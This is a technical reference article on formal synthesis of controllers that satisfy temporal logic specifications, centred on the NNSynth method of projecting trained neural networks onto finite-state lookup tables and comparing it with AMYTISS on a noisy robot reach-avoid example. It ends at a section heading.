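# Projecting neural-network controllers onto verifiable forms to guarantee temporal logic specifications

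## Controllers, temporal logic and formal synthesis

Projecting a neural-network controller onto a verifiable form means replacing a trained network with a nearby controller from a simpler class, whose behaviour can be established mathematically in advance. The technique draws on control engineering and formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that hardware and software behave as required. Neural networks can steer robots, buildings and aircraft, and they can be trained to control systems that older design methods cannot handle. But training does not prove that a network will meet a requirement such as "reach the goal within 16 steps and never hit the obstacle". Formal methods can provide that proof, but the computation required grows steeply with the size of the system. Hybrid methods try to combine the two by using training to find a promising controller and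 formal methods to certify one close to it.

### The robot and its controller

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes its present condition. For a small robot on a flat floor, the state can be just its two position coordinates. The controller (or policy) is the rule that picks a control input from the state at each time step. The controller and system form a closed loop, since each input changes the state and each new state determines the next input.

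The running example is a robot of this kind in the square $[-10,10] \times [-10,10]$. Its input has two parts, a speed $u_1$ and a heading $u_2$ in radians, both between −1 and 1. From position $(x_1, x_2)$ it moves in one step to

$$x_1 + u_1\cos(u_2) + w_1, \qquad x_2 + u_1\sin(u_2) + w_2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent Gaussian noise terms with variance 0.75, so a typical disturbance is about 0.87 units. That is nearly as large as the longest deliberate move. The robot has to reach the goal $[5,7] \times [5,7]$ within 16 steps and stay out of the obstacle $[-2,2] \times [-2,2]$.

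Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues (2020), in *AMYTISS*, used this example to demonstrate a synthesis tool of the same name, and Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *NNSynth*, reused it with the same sets, noise and deadline. Both papers print the second coordinate as $x_2 + u_2\sin(u_2)$, which would make the vertical move independent of the speed and is probably a slip. AMYTISS also multiplies every move by 10 and adds a bounded disturbance. Without the factor of 10, a robot starting at $(-10,-10)$ moves at most one unit per step and is more than 21 units from the goal, so it cannot arrive in 16 steps unless the noise helps. Sun and Shoukry report an average satisfaction probability of 96% over the whole square, which is hard to reconcile with their equations as printed but would make sense if their experiments kept the factor of 10.

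Because of the noise, a state and an input determine only a probability distribution over next states. The rule that assigns this distribution is the stochastic kernel. Suppose the robot stands at $(4,6)$ and drives right at full speed. Its expected next position is $(5,6)$, on the edge of the goal, and integrating the Gaussian over the goal square gives a 37% chance of landing inside. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of inputs and a stochastic kernel. "Markov" means that the probability distribution of the next state depends only on the present state and input. Once a controller fixes every input, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. The satisfaction probability is the probability that a run of this chain meets the specification.

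### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for requirements on sequences of states. Its basic units are atomic propositions, which are each true or false in a given state. For the robot, we need two, *goal* (the position lies in the goal square) and *obstacle*. Labelling each state with the propositions that are true in it turns a run into a sequence of labels, called a word. An LTL formula specifies which words are acceptable.

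Three temporal operators do most of the work:

- "Always p", written $\Box p$, holds if p is true now and at every later step.
- "Eventually p", written $\Diamond p$, holds if p is true now or at some later step.
- "p until q", written $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$, holds if q becomes true at some step and p is true at every step before it.

"Until" is the basic temporal operator. "Eventually q" means "true until q", and "always p" means "not eventually not p" (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*). Nesting the operators gives richer tasks. For example, $\Box\Diamond\,\textit{kitchen}$ requires a robot to keep returning to the kitchen forever, while $\neg b\,\mathcal{U}\,a$ rules out b until a has happened.

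LTL formulas apply to infinite words, but a robot with a deadline produces only a finite run. Such a run can refute "always avoid the obstacle" but cannot confirm it. Two fragments of LTL avoid this problem. Bounded LTL attaches step limits to the operators, so a run of fixed length is enough to decide whether a formula holds. Syntactically co-safe LTL allows negation only directly in front of atomic propositions and leaves out "always". Every infinite word that satisfies a co-safe formula has a finite "good" prefix, and every infinite continuation of that prefix also satisfies the formula.

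The running example fits either fragment, with a small difference in meaning. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, write reach-avoid tasks in the bounded form, which for the robot becomes

$$\Diamond_{[0,16]}\,\textit{goal} \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,16]}\,\neg\textit{obstacle}.$$

The co-safe form is $\neg\textit{obstacle}\;\mathcal{U}\;\textit{goal}$, with the deadline counted separately. A robot that reaches the goal at step 10 and drifts into the obstacle at step 15 violates the first formula but satisfies the co-safe one. The two formulas give the same result if the run ends on arrival, as it does in the standard algorithms for reach-avoid tasks.

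To compute with a formula, one translates it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that updates its state with each new label. Three states are enough for the robot: *under way*, *done* and *failed*. The automaton starts in *under way* and stays there as long as the label is empty. The label *goal* moves it to *done* and the label *obstacle* moves it to *failed*, and it never leaves either of these states. A run meets the until formula exactly when the automaton ends in *done*. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) works through a similar automaton for general safe and target sets.

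The automaton seems unnecessary in this example, but it becomes useful when the task has stages. For "visit A, then B, and avoid the obstacle", the automaton needs an extra state for "A visited, B still to come", and a good controller will steer differently from the same position depending on which stage the robot is in. The usual approach is to pair each state of the system with each state of the automaton and treat the pairs as the states of a larger model. Any LTL task then becomes a question about which pairs the system visits.

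The pairing multiplies the size of the problem, so the size of the automaton matters. For full LTL, the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and Tumova and colleagues note that random systems may need a deterministic automaton whose size is doubly exponential in that length. In practice, the automata are usually much smaller. Co-safe formulas need only a deterministic finite automaton like the robot's, which is one reason researchers working on projection favour them and similar bounded formulas.

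### Reward, verification and synthesis

Training adjusts a network to increase a score other than the probability of satisfying the specification. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that the designer defines, averaged over simulated runs. In imitation learning, it is closeness to an expert's demonstrations.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for hitting the obstacle, and the run ends in either case. A controller that reaches the goal in 90% of runs and crashes in 10% averages 0.8. A controller that reaches the goal in 80% of runs and runs out of time in the rest also averages 0.8, although its satisfaction probability and crash rate are each ten percentage points lower. Sun and Shoukry say they use temporal logic because it is difficult to capture a designer's intent in a reward. They point to "specification gaming", where behaviour scores well but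 misses what the designer wanted. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem with demonstrations, since a network can overfit the examples and go wrong elsewhere.

A designer could instead give a reward of 1 exactly when a run satisfies the specification. The expected reward would then equal the probability of satisfying the specification, so the first objection would no longer apply. The second still would, because training only produces an estimate from sampled runs. Testing the finished network provides statistical evidence, and about 300 independent runs without a failure put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But this rate is an average over starting positions drawn from the test distribution, so the network could still fail almost every time when it starts in some small corner of the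 square.

Formal verification goes further and tries to prove that a finished controller meets the specification in closed loop or, where there is noise, to bound the satisfaction probability. If verification shows that a network fails, sometimes with a concrete counterexample, the designer still has no working controller and must retrain and check again. Synthesis instead constructs a controller from the model and the specification, so that the construction itself provides the guarantee. For a finite MDP the two computations are closely related, since verification computes the satisfaction probability of a given controller and synthesis searches for the controller that maximizes it.

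### Synthesis on a finite-state model

The real robot has infinitely many positions, so the standard approach is to first build a finite-state model, also called an abstraction. Lavaei and colleagues describe the construction in their survey, and it applies to the running example as follows.

The abstraction divides the square into cells with sides of 0.5, giving 40 cells per axis and 1,600 in all. Of these, 16 cover the goal and 64 cover the obstacle. The inputs form a grid with a spacing of 0.1, which gives 21 speeds and 21 headings, or 441 inputs. For each cell and input, the robot starts at the centre of the cell, and integrating the stochastic kernel over each destination cell gives the probability of landing there. One extra absorbing state represents everything outside the square. The result is a finite MDP with 705,600 cell-input pairs.

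Dynamic programming then finds the best controller by working backwards from the deadline. Write $V_t(q)$ for the highest probability of success from cell q at step t. The value is 1 in the goal cells and 0 in the obstacle cells at every step. At step 16 it is 0 everywhere else, because time has run out. For earlier steps,

$$V_t(q) = \max_{u} \sum_{q'} \hat{T}(q' \mid q, u)\, V_{t+1}(q'),$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the table of transition probabilities. In words: try each input, average the success probability over the cells where the robot might land, and keep the best. After 16 backward sweeps, $V_0(q)$ is the best achievable satisfaction probability on the finite model, and the stored inputs form a lookup table with at most 25,600 entries, one per cell and time step. This table is the finite-state controller. To run it on the real robot, find the cell that contains the robot, look up the input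 for the current step and apply it. Dropping the maximum and inserting the inputs of some given finite-state controller turns the same recursion into a verification procedure.

All of this is exact for the finite model but only approximate for the robot. For example, for the cell $[3.5,4] \times [5.5,6]$ and the input "drive right at full speed", the table lists a 28% chance of landing in the goal, calculated from the centre of the cell. The true chance is 19% from the lower left corner and 37% from the upper right. A guarantee for the real robot has to cover such gaps, compounded over 16 steps. Smaller cells shrink the gaps, but the computation they require limits how small they can be.

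### Exponential growth

With 40 cells per axis, an n-dimensional state space has $40^n$ cells. The table below keeps the robot's 441 inputs and changes only the number of state variables. Its last column gives the number of entries in the full transition table, which has one probability for each combination of current cell, input and next cell.

| State variables | Cells | Cell-input pairs | Transition probabilities |
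|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 705,600 | 1.1 billion |
| 3 | 64,000 | 28 million | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 1.1 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 102 million | 45 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Halving the side of the cells multiplies their number by $2^n$, and each extra input variable multiplies the number of cell-input pairs by 21. Software can skip the many transitions whose probability is close to zero, and it can recompute entries when needed instead of storing them. AMYTISS, by Lavaei and colleagues, does both and spreads the work over parallel processors. Their seven-dimensional model of a BMW 320i, with 3.9 million cell-input pairs, took about 14 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor and 21.5 hours on a 72-core cloud machine. These measures reduce the time and memory needed by a large constant factor, but both still grow exponentially with the number of state and input variables.

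A system's dimension can be a misleading measure of how hard synthesis is. AMYTISS also solved a 12-dimensional benchmark in 30 seconds on a laptop, but that benchmark has only 4,096 cells, two per axis, and no control inputs. Lavaei and colleagues advise readers to look at the number of state-input pairs and ignore the dimension. The same advice applies to the 14-dimensional case study in *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024), which presents a later parallel tool.

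Some evidence suggests that a cleverer partition could not avoid this growth. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, treat a finite model as a lossy compression of the system's trajectories and derive a lower bound on its average squared error. With N cells in n dimensions, the bound falls only as $N^{-2/n}$. Halving the typical error therefore requires about $2^n$ times as many cells, the same growth rate as for a plain grid. Their proof covers deterministic systems without control inputs, so it is only suggestive for a noisy robot under control.

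Exploiting a system's special structure can help more than choosing better cells. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the noise acts independently on each coordinate, as it does for the robot, and stores one small table per coordinate instead of a joint one. This reduced memory use by a factor of up to 23 in the paper's experiments. However, the largest benchmark has only four dimensions, and the paper still names scalability as a significant challenge for the field.

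### The train, project, synthesise, lift loop

Most of the 441 inputs in any given cell are poor choices, and a trained network can indicate the few worth considering. A four-stage loop uses this idea. It trains a network, projects it onto a class of controllers that formal methods can handle, synthesises the best controller near the projection and, if the result falls short, lifts it back into a network for more training. This approach grew out of work on controllers written as short programs. PROPEL, the method of *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), alternates between improving a policy by gradient steps and projecting it back onto programs by imitation. REVEL (2020) added formally verified safety to the loop. Sun and Shoukry kept the loop in NNSynth (2021) but replaced the programs with finite-state controllers, because there was already extensive literature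 on analysing such controllers together with the physical systems they steer.

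## Projecting a trained network onto a finite-state model and synthesising a controller

NNSynth's verifiable form is the lookup table described above. Sun and Shoukry assume that the controller must meet a specification with probability at least p and should also keep some quantity low, such as energy use. The network is trained to keep that quantity low. Synthesis then handles the specification with ordinary dynamic programming, except that in each cell it searches only the inputs close to the trained network's output.

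### Training the network

NNSynth can train the network by imitation learning from an expert's recorded runs or by reinforcement learning from the cost function. For reinforcement learning, it simulates a batch of runs, estimates the remaining cost after each step, and adjusts the network's weights to make control inputs followed by low costs more likely.

For the robot, Sun and Shoukry used 121 expert trajectories and a small network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The network receives the time step and the two coordinates, because the best control input can depend on how much time is left. It has about 170 adjustable numbers, while the lookup table has up to 25,600 entries. Training doesn't use the grid, so the computation it needs does not grow with the number of cells.

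Their second reason for training first is that demonstrations can carry preferences about how a system should behave that people often find hard to write down as a formula or a reward. The later steps preserve these preferences only loosely. Among the inputs near the network's output, synthesis picks the one with the highest probability of satisfying the specification, regardless of its cost or how closely it resembles the expert's style.

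### Evaluating the network cell by cell

A network can give a different output at every position, but a finite-state controller has to use the same control input throughout a cell. NNSynth therefore evaluates the network at the centre of each cell and uses that output for the whole cell. It computes transition probabilities for this input alone. For any one time step, that means 1,600 rows of probabilities instead of 705,600.

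Computing a row requires the stochastic kernel. NNSynth starts from a known model of the system plus an unknown error term. It estimates the error term from data by Gaussian process regression, which returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. The next state then has a Gaussian distribution, as in the running example.

With one input per cell, the finite-state model is a Markov chain, and the backward recursion simply computes how well the projected network performs on it. If the result is poor, the model contains nothing better to switch to. NNSynth fixes this by augmentation, which adds inputs around the network's output. If $c_q$ is the centre of cell q and the input has m components, the candidates are

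$$\mathrm{NN}(c_q) + (\pm i_1\delta,\ \ldots,\ \pm i_m\delta), \qquad i_1,\ldots,i_m \in \{0,1,\ldots,I\}.$$

The step $\delta$ sets the spacing of the candidates and the range I sets how far they extend.

The cell $[4,4.5] \times [4,4.5]$ lies just below and to the left of the goal, and its centre is $(4.25, 4.25)$. Suppose the network outputs $(0.5, 0.8)$ there, which means half speed at a heading of about 46 degrees. The expected next position is $(4.60, 4.61)$. The horizontal coordinate lands between 5 and 7 with probability 0.319 and the vertical one with probability 0.323, so the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.103.

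With $\delta = 0.1$ and $I = 5$, the candidates include $(1, 0.8)$, the same heading at full speed. The expected position is now $(4.95, 4.97)$, the two probabilities are 0.467 and 0.476, and the chance of landing in the goal is 0.222. A change of five small steps in one component has more than doubled it. (With the vertical move as Sun and Shoukry print it, the two chances would be 0.13 and 0.19, so the ranking survives the probable slip in their equation.)

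### Running the recursion over nearby inputs

If only one time step remains, the comparison above settles the matter and the table stores $(1, 0.8)$ for this cell. With more time left, a miss is not final, and the value of an input also includes what the robot can still achieve from wherever it lands. Write $N_t(q)$ for the candidates in cell q at step t. The recursion is

$$V_t(q) = \max_{u \in N_t(q)} \Big[\, \hat{T}(\textit{goal} \mid q,u) + \sum_{q'} \hat{T}(q' \mid q,u)\, V_{t+1}(q') \Big],$$

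where the sum runs over cells outside the goal and the obstacle. Landing in the obstacle contributes nothing. The formula matches the full synthesis of the previous section apart from the set $N_t(q)$, which replaces the 441 inputs of the full grid. NNSynth also ignores landing cells beyond a chosen radius, where the probability is close to zero.

The network's output changes with the time step, so each cell can have up to 16 different neighbourhoods, which may reduce the saving. NNSynth skips inputs it has already processed in a cell. But inputs only repeat if the outputs at different steps fall on the same grid of inputs, and the published algorithm has no rounding step to ensure this. Without repeats, 16 neighbourhoods of 100 inputs would total 1,600 inputs per cell, more than the full grid.

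After the last sweep, NNSynth averages $V_0(q)$ over all cells and accepts the controller if the average is at least $p$ plus a margin for the finite-state model's error relative to the real system. Otherwise, it lifts the controller back into a network, trains again and repeats the process. If it reaches the limit on rounds, it returns its latest controller even if the average is still too low, so the designer has to check the average returned with it.

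Because the test uses an average, a controller can pass it and still fail badly from some starting positions. Statistical testing has a similar weakness, but this one is easier to fix because the recursion computes a separate value for every cell. The designer can look up the cells with low values or require a minimum value in each.

The robot's controller had an average success probability of 96% after the first pass, so it needed no further improvement. Of the 1,600 cells, 64 lie in the obstacle and have value 0, so the average over all cells cannot exceed 96%. The reported average therefore means that the controller succeeds almost surely from nearly every other cell. This is plausible with AMYTISS's factor of 10, because a robot that can aim directly at the centre of the goal lands inside it 57% of the time and gets many attempts in 16 steps.

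The guarantee applies to the finite-state controller. The network only narrowed the search for that controller, and the designer could now delete the network. An untrained network would work equally well if its neighbourhoods happened to contain a controller that passes the test.

### Handling a general formula

For a task with stages, the value of a cell also depends on the state of the automaton. Let s be that state, let $\ell(q')$ be the label of the cell where the robot lands, and let $\xi(s, \ell(q'))$ be the automaton's next state. The recursion on pairs is

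$$V_t(q,s) = \max_{u} \sum_{q'} \hat{T}(q' \mid q,u)\, V_{t+1}\big(q',\, \xi(s,\ell(q'))\big).$$

At the deadline, $V_H(q,s)$ is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. In the robot's three-state automaton, *done* always has value 1 and *failed* always has value 0, so each cell has only one value left to compute and the recursion reduces to the simpler one. The labels are well defined only if each cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside each labelled region. A grid with a spacing of 0.5 satisfies this for the robot's goal and obstacle.

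Suppose the robot has to visit the goal and then a second square, $[-7,-5] \times [5,7]$. From the cell at $(4.25, 4.25)$ it should first drive up and to the right, with a control input of about $(1, 0.8)$. After visiting the goal it should leave the same cell in the other direction, and because its heading never exceeds one radian either way, it has to reverse, with a control input of about $(-1, -0.2)$. The two speeds are 20 steps of $\delta$ apart. A network that receives only the position and the time has a single output for both stages, and no small neighbourhood around that output can contain both control inputs. The network therefore needs to receive the automaton state as well.

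This slightly changes how much computation the method needs. In a full search, the transition probabilities depend only on the cell and the input, so the program can compute them once and reuse them for every automaton state. In a local search, each stage has its own neighbourhood, so it may need its own rows of transition probabilities.

Sun and Shoukry write that their framework extends easily to general LTL formulas with a bounded horizon. The recursion supports this, but all three of their benchmarks are safety or reach-avoid tasks. The built-in algorithms in AMYTISS cover only safety, reachability and reach-avoid. For other formulas, Lavaei and colleagues provide a script that exports the finite-state model to PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

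### The projection error

Sun and Shoukry bound how far synthesis moves the controller from the network. They compare the synthesised controller $\Psi$ with $\Psi^*$, the finite-state controller closest to the network in mean-square distance. The bound has one part for the size of the cells and another for the size of the neighbourhood.

Within a cell, the constant input closest to the network is the network's average output over that cell. In n dimensions, no point of a cell with side $\lambda$ is further than $\tfrac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\lambda$ from the centre. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, its average output therefore differs from its output at the centre by at most $\tfrac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\lambda L$. Synthesis starts from the output at the centre and changes each of the m components by at most $\delta I$, which is a total distance of at most $\sqrt{m}\,\delta I$. Adding the two distances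 gives, in every cell,

$$\|\Psi(q) - \Psi^*(q)\| \;\le\; \sqrt{m}\,\delta I + \tfrac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\,\lambda L.$$

Integrating the squared distance over a state space of volume A and taking the square root multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{A}$. Ignoring constants, the error is of order $\delta I + \lambda L$, which is the proposition in the extended version of the paper. The proof there differs slightly and has $2\lambda L$ as its second term. It also needs a fixed grid, although the paper's definition lets the partition vary. With a free choice of partition, a finite-state controller could come arbitrarily close to the network, so there would be no closest one.

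The bound is weak for the robot. The experiment used $\delta = 0.1$ and $I = 10$, so the first term is 1.41. If the network's heading changes by one radian per unit of distance, L is at least 1 and the second term is at least 0.35. The total is then at least about 1.8, compared with a maximum distance of 2.83 between any two inputs in the square $[-1,1] \times [-1,1]$. A smaller neighbourhood would tighten the bound but leave fewer alternatives for synthesis.

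The proposition is useful for analysing cost. If training finds a low-cost network and synthesis stays close to it, the finite-state controller should also have a low cost. Because the proposition is about inputs, it doesn't help establish the satisfaction probability, which comes from the recursion and the margin.

### The comparison with AMYTISS

Sun and Shoukry ran both NNSynth and AMYTISS on a single processor core of a laptop. Besides the robot, they used two benchmarks, each with five state variables. In one, heaters in two of five connected rooms must keep every room between 18.8 and 21.2 degrees for 8 steps. In the other, two traffic lights must keep each of five road segments at 10 vehicles or fewer for 7 steps.

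| | Robot | Room temperature | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1,600 | 7,776 | 12,500 |
| Inputs in the full grid | 441 | 441 | 10,000 |
| NNSynth's average satisfaction probability | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| NNSynth's time | 49 s | 319 s | 368 s |
| AMYTISS's time | 108 s | 34,640 s | 23,100 s |
| Reported speedup | 2 times | 108 times | 62 times |

On the room benchmark, NNSynth takes about five minutes and AMYTISS takes more than nine hours. NNSynth is probably at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is written in Python, while AMYTISS is written in C++ and OpenCL. Still, there are several reasons not to treat the speedups as a measure of what the network contributes.

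For the rooms, NNSynth searched 49 inputs per cell instead of 441. This ninefold reduction leaves another factor of 12 unexplained. AMYTISS took about 10 milliseconds per cell-input pair in this benchmark, compared with 0.15 milliseconds for the robot. The two programs may have processed very different numbers of landing cells, but the experiments do not separate this effect from the choice of inputs.

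The benchmarks also have unusually fine input grids. In the traffic model of Lavaei and colleagues, each light is either red or green, so there are four inputs and about 17 million cells. Sun and Shoukry's version has 100 settings for each light and only 12,500 cells. This favours a method that saves work on inputs but not on cells, since the original version would leave a network almost no inputs to prune.

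Using a single core takes away AMYTISS's main strength, parallel computation. On AMYTISS's own version of the robot task, which has slightly more cells, it took 19 seconds on a 12-thread laptop processor and 0.3 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. NNSynth's recursion could presumably run in parallel too, so the two speedups might combine, but nobody has measured this.

AMYTISS's controller for the robot reached an average of 93%, three points lower than NNSynth's. Sun and Shoukry attribute both NNSynth's higher average and its speed to its smaller search. But searching fewer inputs cannot raise the maximum on the same finite-state model. NNSynth's candidates may fall between AMYTISS's grid points, which could raise its average slightly. The gap more likely comes from differences in how the two programs lay out the cells or compute the average.

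### Where the local search fails

The method assumes that a good input lies close to the network's output, but imitation can easily produce networks for which this is false. If the expert sometimes passes the obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a network trained to minimise squared error will tend towards the average, which is to drive straight ahead. At the cell centre $(-2.75, 0.25)$, just in front of the obstacle, the input $(1, 0)$ leads to a collision in the next step with probability 60%. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $I = 5$, the safest candidate is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which still collides with probability 34%. Reversing at full speed would cut the risk to 2%, but that input is 20 steps of $\delta$ away, so the recursion never considers it.

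A low average may therefore mean that no controller on this grid can meet the specification, or only that the neighbourhood searched around the network did not contain one that can. NNSynth responds by training again, with no proof that the next network will be closer to such a controller. The designer could instead widen the neighbourhood after each failure until it covers the full grid. This would determine whether a suitable controller exists for the given cells and inputs, but it would require the full search that the method was meant to avoid.

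Coarse cells cause a different failure, which no choice of network can repair. Suppose a much less noisy robot has to pass through a corridor between $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_1 = 0.9$. The corridor is wider than a cell, but the cells $[0, 0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$ both overlap a wall. If the finite-state model treats every cell that overlaps a wall as an obstacle, the corridor disappears. If it labels cells by their centres, the corridor stays open but the walls inside the cells are missing from the model. A network's output is also likely to change sharply near a narrow passage, so its output at a cell's centre represents the rest of the cell poorly. Smaller cells would help, but they would bring the exponential growth in computation already described.

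The number of local inputs also grows exponentially with the number of input components, $m$. The printed formula allows $2I+1$ values per component, giving $(2I+1)^m$ candidates. For the robot that is $21^2 = 441$, as many as the full grid contains. But the counts reported for the experiments follow $I^m$, which is 100 for the robot and 49 for the rooms, where $I$ was 7, so the software probably treated $I$ as the number of values per component. For a robot arm with seven motors and $I = 10$, even the smaller formula gives 10 million candidates per cell. The candidates make up a smaller share of the full grid as $m$ grows, so the relative saving improves, but the remaining work soon becomes impractical. The number of cells stays the same, and for systems with many state variables that is usually the larger obstacle.

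### Learning as a guide in other synthesis tools

Recent tools for discrete systems avoid the problem of missed inputs by using a trained model to order the search without changing the set of possible solutions.

*SemML* synthesises controllers from LTL formulas, with an environment that can behave arbitrarily in place of random noise. It translates the formula into an automaton on which the controller and environment play a game. A winning strategy for the controller is a correct controller. The automaton can be very large, but a winning strategy often visits only a small part of it. Each automaton state describes what remains to be satisfied, and a trained model uses these descriptions to predict which parts are worth building first.

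The first version, *SemML* (2025), won the competition tracks for deciding whether a controller exists, which the tool Strix had dominated for years. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) improved the construction of controllers and solved significantly more competition problems than the other leading tools, in much less time. A bad prediction makes *SemML* slower but can't lead to a wrong answer, because a conventional game solver still has to find the winning strategy. *SemML* can also establish that no controller exists, which a failed local search in NNSynth cannot do.

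*Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (Ubukata, Mu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to systems made of interacting components. A program builds the joint state space one transition at a time, and reinforcement learning trains a network to choose the next transition. Each added transition subtracts one point, so the shortest search scores highest. The network receives a graph of what the program has explored and trains on small problems before guiding the search in larger ones. It learned faster and generalised better than earlier learned strategies in four of five problem domains. The exception was a highly symmetrical domain with only local interactions, where the history of the search presumably adds little.

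These results are good evidence that learning can speed up formal synthesis without weakening it. They don't transfer directly to the robot, since neither tool handles continuous states or computes satisfaction probabilities. Two other recent methods work with continuous systems and rearrange the steps of NNSynth.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) avoids projection by training a controller that is already constant on each cell. The controller is a logic circuit with quantised inputs and outputs that gradient descent can still train. A verifier tracks boxes of possible states forward in time. When a box may reach an unsafe state, the method searches for a different input in the cells involved. If it finds none, it goes back one time step and searches again, because a car, for example, may already be moving too fast to brake in time.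 The repair changes only the selected cells, whereas NNSynth may choose a new input in every cell.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure terminates and that every controller it certifies is safe. If the search tries every available input, it will also find a repair whenever one exists within the verifier's approximation. The method repaired unsafe controllers on three benchmarks. However, its guarantees are worst-case over sets of states. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, a robot like the one in the running example would always have some chance of hitting the obstacle, so the method could never certify its controller.

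*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) optimises performance after synthesis, whereas NNSynth first trains a network for performance and then synthesis picks the input with the highest satisfaction probability. The 2026 method uses a finite-state model to find a set of permitted inputs for each situation. While the system runs, model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, chooses the best-performing input from that set. Every permitted input preserves the probability of satisfying the temporal logic specification that was guaranteed by synthesis.

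## How far the real system can depart from the finite-state model

NNSynth accepts a controller only if its average satisfaction probability on the finite-state model exceeds the required probability p by a margin. Sun and Shoukry set this margin to

$$\varsigma = \lambda H \mathcal{A} L_\tau,$$

where $\lambda$ is the cell size, H the horizon, $\mathcal{A}$ the volume of the state space (for the robot, its area) and $L_\tau$ the Lipschitz constant of the stochastic kernel's density. If the formula gave 0.05, a controller would need 95% on the model to guarantee 90% on the real system. For the robot it gives about 476, so no controller could ever pass the test.

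### Where the margin comes from

The finite-state model treats a robot anywhere in a cell as if it stood at the cell's centre. In the earlier example of driving right towards the goal, this replaced a true chance of between 19% and 37% with 28%. Such an error can arise at every step.

Let $W_t(x)$ be the real satisfaction probability from position x at step t, and let $V_t(x)$ be the model's value for the cell that contains x. That cell has centre c, and the controller applies the same input u everywhere in it. The difference between the two values then has two parts:

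$$|W_t(x) - V_t(x)| \le \Big|\int_X \big[\tau(x' \mid x,u) - \tau(x' \mid c,u)\big]\, V_{t+1}(x')\,dx'\Big| + \int_X \tau(x' \mid x,u)\,\big|W_{t+1}(x') - V_{t+1}(x')\big|\,dx'.$$

The first part is the new error from moving the robot to the centre of its cell. The second is the error from later steps, averaged over the places where the robot might land, so it is no larger than the worst error at step t+1.

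Moving the robot by at most $\lambda$ changes the density at any landing point by at most $\lambda L_\tau$. The value $V_{t+1}$ never exceeds 1, so integrating over the whole state space bounds the error added in one step by $\lambda \mathcal{A} L_\tau$. The error is zero at the deadline if no cell straddles the edge of the goal or obstacle. Each of the $H$ steps back from the deadline adds at most $\lambda \mathcal{A} L_\tau$, and summing these bounds gives the margin.

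Sun and Shoukry take this bound from the survey by Lavaei and colleagues. For the controller that is optimal on the finite model, the survey gives a bound twice as large, with a constant that also covers changes in the input. The larger bound isn't necessary for NNSynth, because the argument above holds for any lookup table, however the designer found it. The larger bound matters when estimating how far the table falls short of the best possible controller for the real system.

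### The margin for the robot

The calculations for the robot in this section are this reference's own, based on the grid, noise and deadline that Sun and Shoukry published. In two dimensions, a Gaussian density with standard deviation $\sigma$ is steepest at distance $\sigma$ from its peak, where its slope is

$$L_\tau = \frac{e^{-1/2}}{2\pi\sigma^3} \approx 0.149 \quad \text{for } \sigma^2 = 0.75.$$

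The margin is therefore $0.5 \times 16 \times 400 \times 0.149 \approx 476$. AMYTISS's factor of 10 does not change it, since it shifts all positions in a cell by the same amount. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would require cells with sides of about 0.00005, which means 380,000 cells per axis and roughly $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ in total. These figures are slightly generous, because the derivation allows for any two points in a cell, which can be a full diagonal apart. Using the diagonal raises the margin to 673.

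A single step contributes 29.7 to the bound, while the real error in the example above is at most 0.09. The bound is loose because it assumes the two densities differ by the maximum amount at every point of the square. But the robot nearly always lands within three units of its expected position, and both densities are close to zero everywhere else.

The total variation distance avoids this problem. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it also limits how much the average of any function between 0 and 1 can differ. It can therefore replace $\lambda \mathcal{A} L_\tau$ as the bound on the new error. For two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$ and means a distance d apart, it equals

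$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. No point of a cell is more than 0.354 from the centre, so the error per step is at most 0.162 and the total over 16 steps is about 2.6. That still guarantees nothing on the published grid. But a margin of 0.05 now needs cells with sides of about 0.0096, or 4.3 million cells, which is a large number but no longer an absurd one.

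The bound is also smaller when runs end early. The robot can make no more errors after it reaches the goal, so the bound depends only on the average number of steps before a run ends, which the designer can compute on the finite model. If that average is four for some cell, the bound for that cell falls from 2.6 to 0.65.

The survey's example is a single heated room, with cells of 0.005 degrees, a safe range of 19 to 21 degrees and a horizon of 100 steps. For a given controller, Lavaei and colleagues report a bound of 0.19. They leave the width of the safe range out of their calculation, although their theorem includes it. The omission seems harmless, because the constant they use, 0.39, is almost exactly what total variation gives for this system. Their two bounds for optimal control are 8.51 and 17.02, and they call both vacuous.

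### Small noise

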